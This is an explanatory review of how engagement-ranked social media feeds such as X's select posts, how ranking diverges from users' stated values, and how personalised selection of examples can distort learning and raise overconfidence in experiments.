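# How personalisation tuned to predicted engagement affects understanding, shared framings and different groups of users

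## How does a feed tuned to predicted engagement choose what each person sees?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a larger pool. Social media feeds, video apps, news sites and online shops all use recommender systems. Many of the largest systems order items by predicted engagement, a model's estimate of how likely a user is to click, like, reply to, share or keep watching an item. The estimate differs from user to user, so two people who open the same app at the same moment see different things. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports critics' worry that this kind of ranking favours sensational and polarising posts that confirm people's identities. Related worries are that it leaves people with a poorer grasp of events or fewer stories in common, and that some users fare worse than others. How plausible these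 worries are depends on how the selection works.

Recommendation systems follow much the same steps across platforms. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training such systems, divides a typical pipeline into candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. The best-documented case is X (formerly Twitter), which published much of its ranking code in March 2023 and a new version in 2026.

### From a pool of posts to a set of predictions

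Running a platform's best model on every post for every person who opens the app would take too much computation, so software first gathers a manageable set of candidates. In the usual method, described in *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025), the system represents each user and each item as a list of numbers and retrieves the items whose numbers are close to the user's. This stage is designed to miss few relevant items, and it can let in some irrelevant ones because later stages will rank them lower.

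Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, reconstruct X's 2023 pipeline and put the pool at roughly 1,500 candidate posts per request, about half from accounts the user follows and the rest from elsewhere on the platform. X's documentation from May 2026 describes the same two sources. Personalisation starts before scoring, because a post outside the pool cannot appear in the feed, however well it would have scored.

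A simple model then trims the pool, and a large neural network predicts how the user will respond to each remaining post. In X's 2023 system, the network used several thousand features of the user, the author, the post and past engagement to estimate a separate probability for each kind of response, including replies, reposts, likes, profile clicks and negative feedback. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of the code, counts about sixty predictions per post in the version that X published in August 2026. *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes the underlying logic as actuarial, since the system bases its predictions on how similar users responded to similar posts.

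Much of the prediction that a viewer will like a post reflects how often that viewer likes posts in general. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta engineers about Instagram's main feed, reports a rank correlation of 0.69 between the like prediction and the viewer's past rate of liking. (At 1, sorting by either number would give the same order.) For follows, the correlation was only 0.15. The viewer's habit is the same for every post in one request, so it doesn't change how posts rank on likes alone. But it changes how much likes count relative to other responses, so someone who likes nearly everything gets a feed in which likes carry extra weight.

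### The score

The system now has a row of probabilities for each post and needs a single number to sort by. The standard solution is a weighted sum:

score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

Suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. For one viewer, post A has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. Post B has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34. Post B appears first, although the viewer is less than half as likely to like it. With the same predictions, post A would appear first if a reply counted for less than three likes, because its chance of a like is 0.06 higher and its chance of a reply is 0.02 lower.

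Li and Gao distinguish estimating the probabilities, a forecasting task that can be done rightly or wrongly, from setting the weights, which is the platform's judgement about what each response is worth. X's 2023 weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, so a reply was worth 27 likes. In August 2026 X published a reply weight of 5.0 and kept the like at 0.5, which lowered the ratio to 10, the same as in the invented example. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's commentary on the code as of early December 2026, gives the like weight as 0.708 and reports that the penalty on a predicted "not interested" had grown from 43.2 in August to 55.72.

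Meta uses an automated search to make many of its decisions about weights. Chen and colleagues describe an optimiser that adjusts Instagram's weights in live experiments to improve a few company-wide measures, and Meta counts sessions and daily active users among its core metrics. Engagement therefore affects ranking in two ways. Predicted responses make up the score, and people's actual behaviour in the experiments helps decide which version of the score Meta keeps.

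The weights apply to predictions of what a viewer will do, though people often misread them as applying to past actions. X's August code gave a predicted report a weight of −234 and a predicted like a weight of 0.5. As JOPR explains, the formula uses the chance that this viewer will report this post and doesn't count reports, so the circulating claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5) is wrong. The chance of a report is usually tiny. A chance of 1 in 10,000 takes about 0.023 off the score, less than half of what a 0.10 chance of a like adds.

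The sum also includes more kinds of responses than it used to. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*, an analysis of the 2023 release, found no sign that the formula used predictions of whether a user would pause over a post. By August 2026, X's formula included predicted viewing time, weighted at 0.004 per second. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that in October Elon Musk, who controls the company, said it was developing models that better predict viewing time and whether users finish reading.

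JOPR lists several adjustments that X's code makes to posts' scores after calculating the weighted sum. The system multiplies the score of a post from an account the viewer does not follow by 0.75. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down to a floor of 25%. The system also penalises posts that closely resemble each other. In the example, if post B came from an account the viewer does not follow, its score would fall from 0.34 to about 0.26, which is still higher than A's. If it were also that account's second post in the feed, its score would fall to about 0.16 and A would appear first. Advertising can change the order again. *Recommended Selves* repeats a caution from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray that no real platform optimises for engagement alone.

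### The feedback loop

The system uses users' responses to the feed as data for its next predictions. This is a problem because those responses depend on where the system placed a post as well as on users' interest in it.

In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested how a post's position affects whether people choose it. They showed 585 participants screenshots of r/popular, the trending list that Reddit shows to visitors who have not logged in, and rotated the same ten posts through the ten positions. Participants picked one to three posts they would like to read more about. Moving a post from the top to positions 6–10 lowered its odds of selection by about 40%. Ratings of a post's relevance, trustworthiness and quality did not differ significantly by position, and participants rarely named position as a reason for their choice.

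A feed tuned to predicted engagement can make a chance difference in early data grow. Suppose a viewer is equally interested in cycling and cooking, and would respond to 11% of posts on either subject near the top of a feed. By luck, the early data show 12% for cycling and 10% for cooking. The system therefore puts cycling at the top and cooking lower down, where the odds of a response are 40% lower. The next batch of data shows about 11% for cycling and 7% for cooking. The gap has doubled from two percentage points to four, although the viewer's interests have not changed. If the system then shows less cooking, it also collects less of the evidence that would correct the mistake.

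Some ranking formulas include the feedback loop directly. In the simulated system of *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026), 23% of a post's score depends on how often the user has liked or commented on the same author before, so each like raises the scores of that author's later posts for that user. The loop can also run across a whole audience. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) models a platform that shows a new video to between 200 and 500 people and distributes it more widely only if more than 15% engage. With 200 first viewers, a video reaches the general pool if 31 people respond but not if 29 do, so a difference of two people can determine how widely it is shown.

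Platforms can weaken this feedback loop. X's code can lift a little-seen post by a small account to around position 15 or 16, which provides some evidence about posts that the ordinary ranking would place too low for many people to see. Engineers can also estimate how a post's position affects engagement and remove that effect from the training data or the prediction. How much these steps weaken the loop on a given platform has to be measured.

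### Personalisation and the engagement target

A feed tuned to predicted engagement combines two design choices that people tend to conflate in public arguments about "the algorithm". Personalisation means that different people see different things. The engagement target means that the system picks items for the response it predicts they will draw. A platform can use either without the other.

| | Engagement decides the order | Something else decides the order |
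|---|---|---|
| **Each user sees a different selection** | Instagram's main feed, which ranks by each viewer's predicted responses | The "Uprank Bridging" feed that Stray and colleagues tested, which reorders each person's posts by signs of compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| **Every user sees the same selection** | Reddit's r/popular for logged-out visitors, which ranks by engagement that posts have already drawn | The main page of English Wikipedia, which volunteer editors put together |

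These categories overlap somewhat. The Uprank Bridging feed, for example, started from posts that the platforms' own rankings had already picked. But the distinction still affects what results to expect. A trending list that favours outrage shows everyone the same outrage, so people may end up misinformed but still have plenty to talk about with each other. A personalised feed with a worthier target could leave people better informed but with less in common to talk about.

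The most common comparison in this research is between an engagement-ranked feed and a reverse-chronological one, which shows posts newest first. A chronological feed of followed accounts still differs between users, because they follow different accounts. Switching to it removes the engagement predictions and usually removes posts from strangers too, so a difference between the two feeds can't be attributed to the engagement target alone. The baseline has also changed on X, which began ranking its Following feed algorithmically in November 2025, according to a news report cited by *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026).

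### Outcomes that researchers can measure

Claims that feeds damage "understanding" or "common ground" need outcomes that someone could score.

Comprehension is how well a person can answer questions about a subject after seeing material on it. Researchers measure it with tests that ask people to recall facts, tell true statements from false ones, or apply an idea to a new case. Feeling well informed is different from comprehension, so researchers have to ask about it separately.

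Framing is presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out, which suggests what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done. One report on a flood may focus on neglected drains and another on a warming climate, even though every fact in both is correct. Researchers code articles for the problem, cause and remedy they present, then count how often each framing reaches each user. They can also ask people to explain the event and note which framing they use.

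Shared interpretation is the degree to which people know of the same events and understand them in terms that others recognise. It has two parts, and one can be high while the other is low. The first is overlap in the stories people see, which researchers measure with a fragmentation score, among other measures. The second is similarity in how people explain those stories, which requires surveys or interviews to measure.

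A subgroup effect is one that differs in size or direction between kinds of users. The average effect can be zero even when half the sample gains and the other half loses by the same amount. With two groups of equal size, detecting a difference between them takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size, so many experiments large enough to measure an average are too small to compare groups.

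### What each research design can show

Audits inspect a system from outside. Some auditors read the code, which shows the formula and the weights, but without live data they can't tell which posts rise for whom. Their findings also go out of date quickly. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists Musk's announcements about the recommender, including a promise to update it every 24 to 48 hours and a plan to replace it with a lightweight version of Grok, the language model that X uses. Other auditors record what the system shows to real or test accounts and compare it with a stated baseline feed. This measures amplification, or how much more often the ranking shows a kind of content than the baseline does. Neither kind of audit measures how the feed affects people's knowledge or opinions.

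A randomised field experiment is the strongest design for measuring how a feed's ranking affects attitudes. Stray and colleagues had 9,386 adults use a browser extension that intercepted the top 30 to 50 items on Facebook, Reddit and X. The extension left the platform's order unchanged for 2,729 of them and gave the rest one of five alternative rankings. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants were assigned to feeds at random, so a systematic difference in later attitudes comes from the feed. The experiment had three limits: the extension worked only on desktop computers, 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned that way, and the people who write the posts had no reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would have a larger effect because it would also change what people post, but their design could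 not test this.

Chan and colleagues could isolate the effect of position because they chose every post and every order, which no outsider can do on the live Reddit. Their laboratory feed was less realistic, though, since participants looked at static screenshots and chose posts because the task required it.

Simulations can change one component and hold everything else constant. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranker, calibrated it on posts from the 2024 election and swapped only the scoring rule, which they note audits and field experiments cannot do. Simulations can also run the feedback loop for as long as the researcher likes. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics* (2025), for example, feeds simulated users' likes, watch rates and recent viral hits back into the next recommendations. The results depend on the rules for how simulated users respond. A simulation can show that a mechanism would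 produce an effect under those rules, but data from real users are needed to show that the effect occurs in practice.

### Reading the size of an effect

Studies report effects in units that are easy to confuse. A 40% fall in odds, as in the Reddit experiment, is different from a fall of 40 percentage points. If 20% of people would pick a post at the top, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A 40% fall reduces the odds to 0.15, or about 13% of people. That is a drop of about seven percentage points, or 35% of the original figure.

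Stray and colleagues' alternative rankings together lowered an index of affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other, by 0.027 standard deviations (SD). The SD is a unit based on how much people normally differ on a measure. A shift of 0.027 SD moves a person in the middle of the distribution by only about one percentile point. One component of the index, the gap in warmth on a 100-point scale, narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, so the change reversed roughly two and a half years of growth.

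When effects are small, a null result may only mean that the study had too few participants to detect them. In a simple experiment with 1,000 people in two equal groups, the 95% margin of error on a difference is about 0.12 SD either way. A study of that size could easily miss an effect several times as large as the one that Stray and colleagues detected.

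## Why does engagement depart from what people say they value?

Ranking by predicted engagement makes sense if people's behaviour shows what they want, an assumption that economists call revealed preference. If the assumption held, people would place more value on a feed that drew more clicks and longer visits. Researchers check it against stated preferences, what users say they want or value when asked. Behaviour and stated preferences often agree, but they sometimes differ, including on politics.

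### A model of users who can't stop

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan explain the gap between engagement and what people value with a bowl of crisps in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). When a party guest finishes the bowl, the host can't tell from the empty bowl whether to refill it. The guest may love crisps, or may have kept eating because the bowl was there and hope that the host will move it. The same guest might be glad of more salad.

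Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item, the user goes straight on to the next one if the item appealed to the impulsive self. Otherwise, the considered self decides whether to leave. The considered self also decides whether to open the app, and the researchers treat its preferences as what the user really wants.

Four quantities determine what happens:

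- v is the average value of an item while the user still wants to be there.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the user still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item pulls the user on regardless, which the paper calls "moreishness".

A session then has a wanted part, which averages 1/(1 − q) items and gains the user v − W on each. An unwanted tail follows, averaging p/(1 − p) items and costing W on each. Adding the two parts gives:

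average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 3 and W is 1. The table shows an invented starting point and two ways a platform might change its content.

| | q | p | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Content that stays interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
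| Content that is harder to stop watching | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |

Both changes raise the average session from five items to nine. One nearly doubles the benefit and the other cuts it by 40%, but a platform that measures only session length would record the same improvement. If the platform kept making the content harder to stop watching, sessions would keep lengthening until they reached 15 items, when the benefit would be zero. Beyond that, the user would stop opening the app.

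Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform's only goal is to make its users better off, so this result does not depend on greed. They prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising users' benefit when no available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. When maximising engagement fails users, the more engaging content must either be more moreish or hold their interest for longer while giving them less per item. A long series of instructional videos does the latter if one short video would have answered the question.

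This simple model draws items at random and doesn't update them during a session, whereas real feeds adapt, and it can't be used to estimate how large the gap is on any actual platform. It does suggest that platforms could get helpful extra data by asking people how long they had meant to stay. In the example, users of the hard-to-stop feed would say they had meant to stay for five items, though they consumed nine.

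Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested a version of the same conflict. They asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each of 52 news articles, and trained models to predict both answers. They then gave 6,488 new participants a recommendation based on one of the two predictions or picked at random. The main comparison covered the 2,504 people for whom the two models chose different articles.

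People chose to read the "actual" recommendation more often than the "ideal" one (52% against 40%) and enjoyed it more (4.02 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale). But those who read the "ideal" article felt more strongly that it had made them better off (3.91 against 3.20) and that they had spent their time well (4.26 against 3.87). Both kinds of recommendation were personalised, so the difference comes from what they targeted. Both also scored higher than the random article on every measure. However, the experiment covered only one article per person, whereas a feed makes the same choice hundreds of times.

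### The tweets that engagement picked

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, looked for the gap between engagement and stated preferences in people's own Twitter timelines. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 US users and collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw the tweets from both timelines in shuffled order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also said whether it was hostile to the author's political opponents and how it left them feeling about each side.

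Ranking increased the anger and hostility that were already common in the chronological timeline. Tweets in the ranked timeline expressed more anger than the chronological ones by 0.47 SD, or by 0.75 SD among political tweets alone. An earlier version of *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that 62% of political tweets in the ranked timeline expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological timeline.

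The ranked tweets made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08 SD. Readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also a little happier. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to improve people's mood, reasoning that platforms test whether their rankings bring users back.

People wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 SD, but wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend much more time on the site with the ranked timeline.

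Participants gave these reactions to single tweets when asked, and the reactions may not last. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Some of the extra anger may also have come from strangers' tweets, which only the ranked timeline could include.

### Stated values and X's "For You" feed

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines which posts X's ranking was more likely to promote into the "For You" feed in late 2024. It covers only posts from accounts that users followed, which avoids the problem of strangers' posts.

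The researchers recruited 715 active US users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and political party, and used a browser extension to collect each person's "For You" and "Following" feeds. A survey measured how much importance each person placed on 19 values, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. These values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which researchers have tested in many cultures. A language model trained on human ratings then scored how strongly each post expressed each value.

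Epstein and colleagues then correlated each person's ranking of the values with the values in the posts. A correlation of −1 would mean that one order reversed the other. The average was 0.30 for the accounts people followed, so people mostly followed accounts that shared their priorities. It was −0.15 for the posts the algorithm amplified. Among posts from accounts people had chosen to follow, the algorithm had a weak tendency to pick those that fitted their values less well.

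It was much stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second, preregistered study, the figure was similar for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). There is therefore good evidence that X amplifies what Democrats do not value, but its ranking seems to have been roughly neutral for Republicans. Members of both parties overestimated how well the feed suited their values.

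The study's proposed explanation for the gap is replies. Over the 24 hours after the feeds were collected, people tended to like and repost things that fitted their values. The correlations for likes were 0.25 among Democrats and 0.22 among Republicans, and for reposts they were 0.41 and 0.28. Replies, which people often write in order to argue, had correlations near zero, at −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans.

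Replies made up only 6.8% of these interactions, but X's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If the predictions had matched actual rates, replies would have supplied between half and two-thirds of the combined score from likes, reposts and replies. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop. When someone argues with a post, the system predicts that they will reply to similar posts and shows them more, which leads to more arguments.

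The evidence for the loop is thin. The data on individual behaviour cover 961 interactions by 149 people, of which only about 65 were replies. The study is also observational. Nobody changed how often people replied or how much weight X gave to replies, so it can't show that replying caused the mismatch. Epstein and colleagues call for an experiment that could.

The posts that drew the most engagement across X fitted Republicans' values better, so one possible explanation for the party difference is that Democrats saw more posts they disagreed with. Another is that Democrats may be quicker to reply to posts they dislike. Epstein mentioned both possibilities in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) and declined to choose between them.

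A third possibility is that the ranking would suit Democrats worse even if it applied the same boosts to everybody, with no personal feedback loop. It gave its largest boosts to posts about following rules, security in society and tradition, and it demoted posts about caring, dependability and concern for others. If Democrats care less than Republicans about the first group of values and more about the second, the gap would come from the engagement target, and personalisation would contribute little. An experiment that removed replies from some users' scores would help to separate these explanations.

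X has changed its ranking since the study. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, responded to the 404 Media article in August 2026. He confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies but wrote that "this is no longer true". He said that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait, and that X knew angry replies were bringing people more of it. In July, X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The passage that 404 Media quoted does not explain how X measured this. Still, Bier too blames replies, which supports the study on its least certain point.

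By early December, X's published code also included labels for posts that push people to reply. Mick reads the code as removing the points these posts would otherwise get for predicted replies, but one switch is missing from the public version, so outsiders can't confirm that the rule is in force. Epstein and colleagues measured the party gap on X in autumn 2024, and it may be larger or smaller now.

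### Feeds built from stated values

If engagement is a poor guide to what people value, a platform could ask them what they value and rank posts by the answers. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues built such a ranking from the same 19 values in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2026). A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The system ranks posts by the weighted sum of these scores, as X ranks them by a weighted sum of predicted responses. If a user sets caring to 1 and power to −1, a post that scores 5 on caring and 2 on power gets 3 points from these two values.

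People can tell when a feed follows a value they have named, but a mixture of values is harder to recognise. In the first of two experiments, in March 2025, 141 people compared pairs of feeds made from their own "For You" posts. One feed kept X's order, and the other ranked posts by a value the person had rated highly in a questionnaire. Participants identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, against 50% by chance. In the second, that July, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, and those who changed more than one did so 62% of the time.

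Among the 47 participants who could move all 19 sliders, the new order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. This alone doesn't show that X's order went against people's values, because sorting posts by almost anything unrelated to engagement would give a figure near zero. Stronger evidence is that the new feeds gained most in posts about the welfare of others, the group of values that Epstein and colleagues found X's ranking demoted. The experiments tested whether people could recognise their feed, and didn't establish whether they would prefer it after a month.

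For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Each participant put together a news feed for a fictional person. These feeds had more reliable sources than a reference feed built to maximise engagement, and the participants rated them as more satisfying. The participants also included posts that the fictional person would find entertaining or relevant. Because the researchers left out people who had no such gap between what they wanted and what they engaged with, the study doesn't show how common the gap is.

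People find it hard to know what to ask for in a feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had people design custom feeds for the social network Bluesky. Users who wrote their own description often missed gaps and awkward cases in it. They significantly preferred the feeds produced from a guided interview that covered those cases.

People also forget to keep their preferences up to date. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested a browser extension for Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos, with 15 people over ten days. One group got brief questions and suggestions as they scrolled, and the extension regularly adjusted their feed to match their answers. The other group could also state preferences and adjust the feed, but had to remember to do it. Members of the prompted group refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, and the others 0.14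 times. The prompted group said they wanted to see 49% of their videos, compared with 20% in the other group. These figures are rough, with seven or eight people in each group, but they suggest that a settings page would do little on its own, because the platform keeps learning from behaviour after users forget their settings.

### Can people's stated values be trusted?

Stated preferences can be biased too. People may tell a researcher that they want serious journalism because it sounds better than celebrity gossip. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this pressure by having participants choose for a fictional person, but that introduces another bias, since it is easy to choose a demanding feed for someone else to read. Participants in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment enjoyed their "ideal" articles less, and a platform that ignored enjoyment would override something people also want.

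Behavioural evidence partly answers this objection. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. If the answers did not reflect what people value, ranking by them should not bring people back. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, retention is also a better guide to what people value than session length, because the considered self decides whether to open the app. However, platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, which makes stated preferences harder to predict.

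The more serious worry is that people will ask for a feed that agrees with them. Milli and colleagues tested this by re-sorting each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them, and keeping the top ten. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The timeline also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards their opponents.

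Engagement ranking raised the share of political tweets from the other side from 11% in the chronological timeline to 16%, although many of those tweets probably appeared because they provoked people. On this evidence, engagement ranking shows people more tweets from their opponents in a form they dislike, and ranking by stated preference reduces that dislike partly by removing opponents' tweets.

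It is unclear how far this would happen on a real platform. The re-sorting used only 20 tweets per person, about half of them already selected for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose. The result may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast it with earlier work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own group. In the *Compass* trial, the two groups' feeds were about equally diverse, and Kim and colleagues' participants said they wanted diversity, among other things.

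The researchers who propose value-based feeds share the worry. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds in which everything matches the user's values would be "a very scary and dark reality". Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* reports that he also cautioned that the team's re-ranking extension could end up echoing personal tastes. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far any user can raise or lower a value relative to the rest of the population, so that nobody can filter out a competing value completely.

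Milli and colleagues tried a smaller fix. Participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent about each tweet, so many tweets tied. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, instead of at random, sharply reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The new timeline satisfied stated preferences just as well, because it only reordered tweets that people had rated equally.

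## Does personalised selection change how well people understand a subject?

Someone can value everything a feed shows them and still understand the subject poorly, because the feed may have left out things they needed to know. To detect this, researchers need to know what a full understanding of the subject would include. Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner (2025) met this requirement by inventing a subject for their study, *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*.

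### Learning to tell aliens apart

Participants studied crystal-like aliens that belonged to eight categories. Each alien had six features, including its brightness, its orientation and the radius of a circle. Participants couldn't have known anything about the aliens beforehand, and the researchers didn't tell them how many categories there were. The science news site SciTechDaily reports 346 online participants, while Dolan (2025), in *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds*, reports 343.

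Participants studied 128 aliens one at a time. Grey boxes hid the features, and clicking a box uncovered what was behind it. The groups differed in who chose the aliens:

- The control group saw all eight categories equally often, in random order, and had to uncover every feature.
- The self-directed group chose which categories to study and which features to uncover.
- Three personalised groups saw aliens that an algorithm picked for them. For one of these groups, the software also uncovered the features in order, starting with those the person looked at most.

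The algorithm kept a running estimate of how likely each participant was to look at each feature. The estimate was (times looked + 1) / (aliens seen + 2), so it started at 0.5. If someone had looked at brightness on nine of the first ten aliens and at curvature on two, the estimates would be 10/12 (0.83) for brightness and 3/12 (0.25) for curvature.

A formula fitted to the self-directed group's clicks then predicted how many features this person would uncover on each of the 32 aliens in the pool. The algorithm picked one at random from the 12 aliens with the highest predictions, favouring those with higher predictions, so the other 20 could not appear at that point. Bahg and colleagues adapted this method from a 2016 paper on YouTube's recommender system, using the number of features uncovered as the measure of engagement instead of the chance of watching a video.

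The main analysis covers 200 people and two arrangements of the categories, a "ring" in which each category resembled its neighbours and a "cluster" with no regular pattern. The feed narrowed what people saw. Of the 120 people in the personalised groups, 109 missed at least one of the eight categories entirely. Although the algorithm picked aliens for the clicks they would draw, Dolan reports that the personalised groups uncovered fewer features than the self-directed group and became more selective as they went on.

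### What the test found

Participants then sorted new aliens into categories and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The test covered all eight categories equally, so some loss of accuracy was unavoidable for anyone who had not seen them all. A person who had learnt six categories perfectly but never seen the other two would score 75%, plus any lucky guesses.

Bahg and colleagues compared each group with the control group using Bayes factors. Each Bayes factor is the probability of the results if the group really did worse than the control group, divided by their probability if there was no difference. By convention, a factor above about 3 counts as substantial evidence that the group did worse, and one above 10 as strong evidence. A factor below 1 favours no difference.

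| Compared with the control group | Ring | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised groups: overall pattern of errors | 3.7 to 10.7 | 6.5 to 29.5 |
| Personalised groups: share of correct answers | 1.4 to 2.2 | 3.4 to 10.2 |
| Self-directed group: overall pattern of errors | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Self-directed group: share of correct answers | 0.24 | 0.66 |

The evidence against personalised selection is fairly good in the pattern of errors, meaning how often people were wrong and which wrong category they chose. In the share of correct answers alone, the evidence is weak for the ring and better for the cluster.

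Two other results were less favourable to the hypothesis. In a separate task, participants used a slider to show how strongly they believed that two aliens belonged to the same category. This should have revealed any distortion that personalisation caused in their mental picture of the categories, but most comparisons were inconclusive, and one favoured no difference by about four to one. The researchers also tested a third arrangement, with categories in pairs that were hard to tell apart. The control group confused them too, and the personalised groups did no worse. Bahg and colleagues attributed this to the task being too difficult.

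The test let people choose category labels they had never seen, so they could indicate that an alien seemed new. The Debrief's *Personalization Algorithms Are Quietly Changing How Your Brain Learns, New Study Warns* reports that people in the personalised groups rarely did this. They assigned unfamiliar aliens to familiar categories and, more surprisingly, were confident in those choices.

When people answered correctly, they were more confident about the kinds of alien their study phase had covered better. When people in the personalised groups answered wrongly, they tended to be more confident about aliens their study phase had hardly covered. SciTechDaily quotes Bahg as saying that participants were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Bahg and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis of trends in the ratings, so it needs a replication designed to test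 for it.

### Why a skewed sample can make people confident

People usually treat the examples they have seen as typical. This is reasonable if the examples arrive more or less at random, but a recommender system doesn't select them at random, and its users rarely know how it selects them.

The researchers give the example, repeated by SciTechDaily, of someone exploring another country's films. The viewer happens to start with an action thriller, so the streaming service recommends more of them, and the viewer forms a lopsided idea of the country's cinema. Further viewing doesn't help. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 25% of the country's films are thrillers, but the service is nine times as likely to show this viewer any given thriller as any given film of another kind. Thrillers will then make up 75% of what the viewer sees.

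| Films seen | Thrillers among them | Share of thrillers the viewer would infer (95% range) | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 56% to 94% | 25% |
| 80 | 60 | 66% to 84% | 25% |

The ranges are calculated as if the films were a random sample. As the viewer watches more, the range shrinks around the wrong answer. Someone who had seen only 20 randomly chosen films would be less certain and probably much closer to the truth.

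A viewer who knew about the nine-to-one preference could correct for it. The viewer sees three thrillers for every one film of another kind. Dividing the three by nine gives one thriller for every three other films, or 25% thrillers. But streaming services don't publish the preference ratio for each viewer.

This example explains how people misjudge what is common, but not why they are confident about a category they have never seen. Bahg, Day and colleagues suggest an explanation in *The effects of personalization on category learning*, a 2022 conference paper on the alien task. They fitted a model of attention and memory to participants' answers. In the model, confidence rises if people assume that features they haven't looked at resemble the ones they have.

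Suppose a new alien matches a familiar category on brightness and curvature but differs on the other four features. Someone used to checking only brightness and curvature sees a complete match and feels sure, while someone who checks all six features sees four mismatches and has good reason to hesitate. The personalised groups tended to check fewer features, so they had fewer chances to notice that an alien was new.

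These effects can occur without wishful thinking. Bahg, Galdo and colleagues (2021), in *How personalization guides (or distorts) learning*, had earlier simulated a learner with no beliefs to defend and no aim except to learn the categories. When an algorithm chose its examples, the simulated learner formed distorted categories and was more confident than its accuracy justified. The simulation and the later model come from the same group and rest on similar assumptions about memory, so they show that the mechanism would be enough to produce the effect but can't rule out other explanations for what the human participants did.

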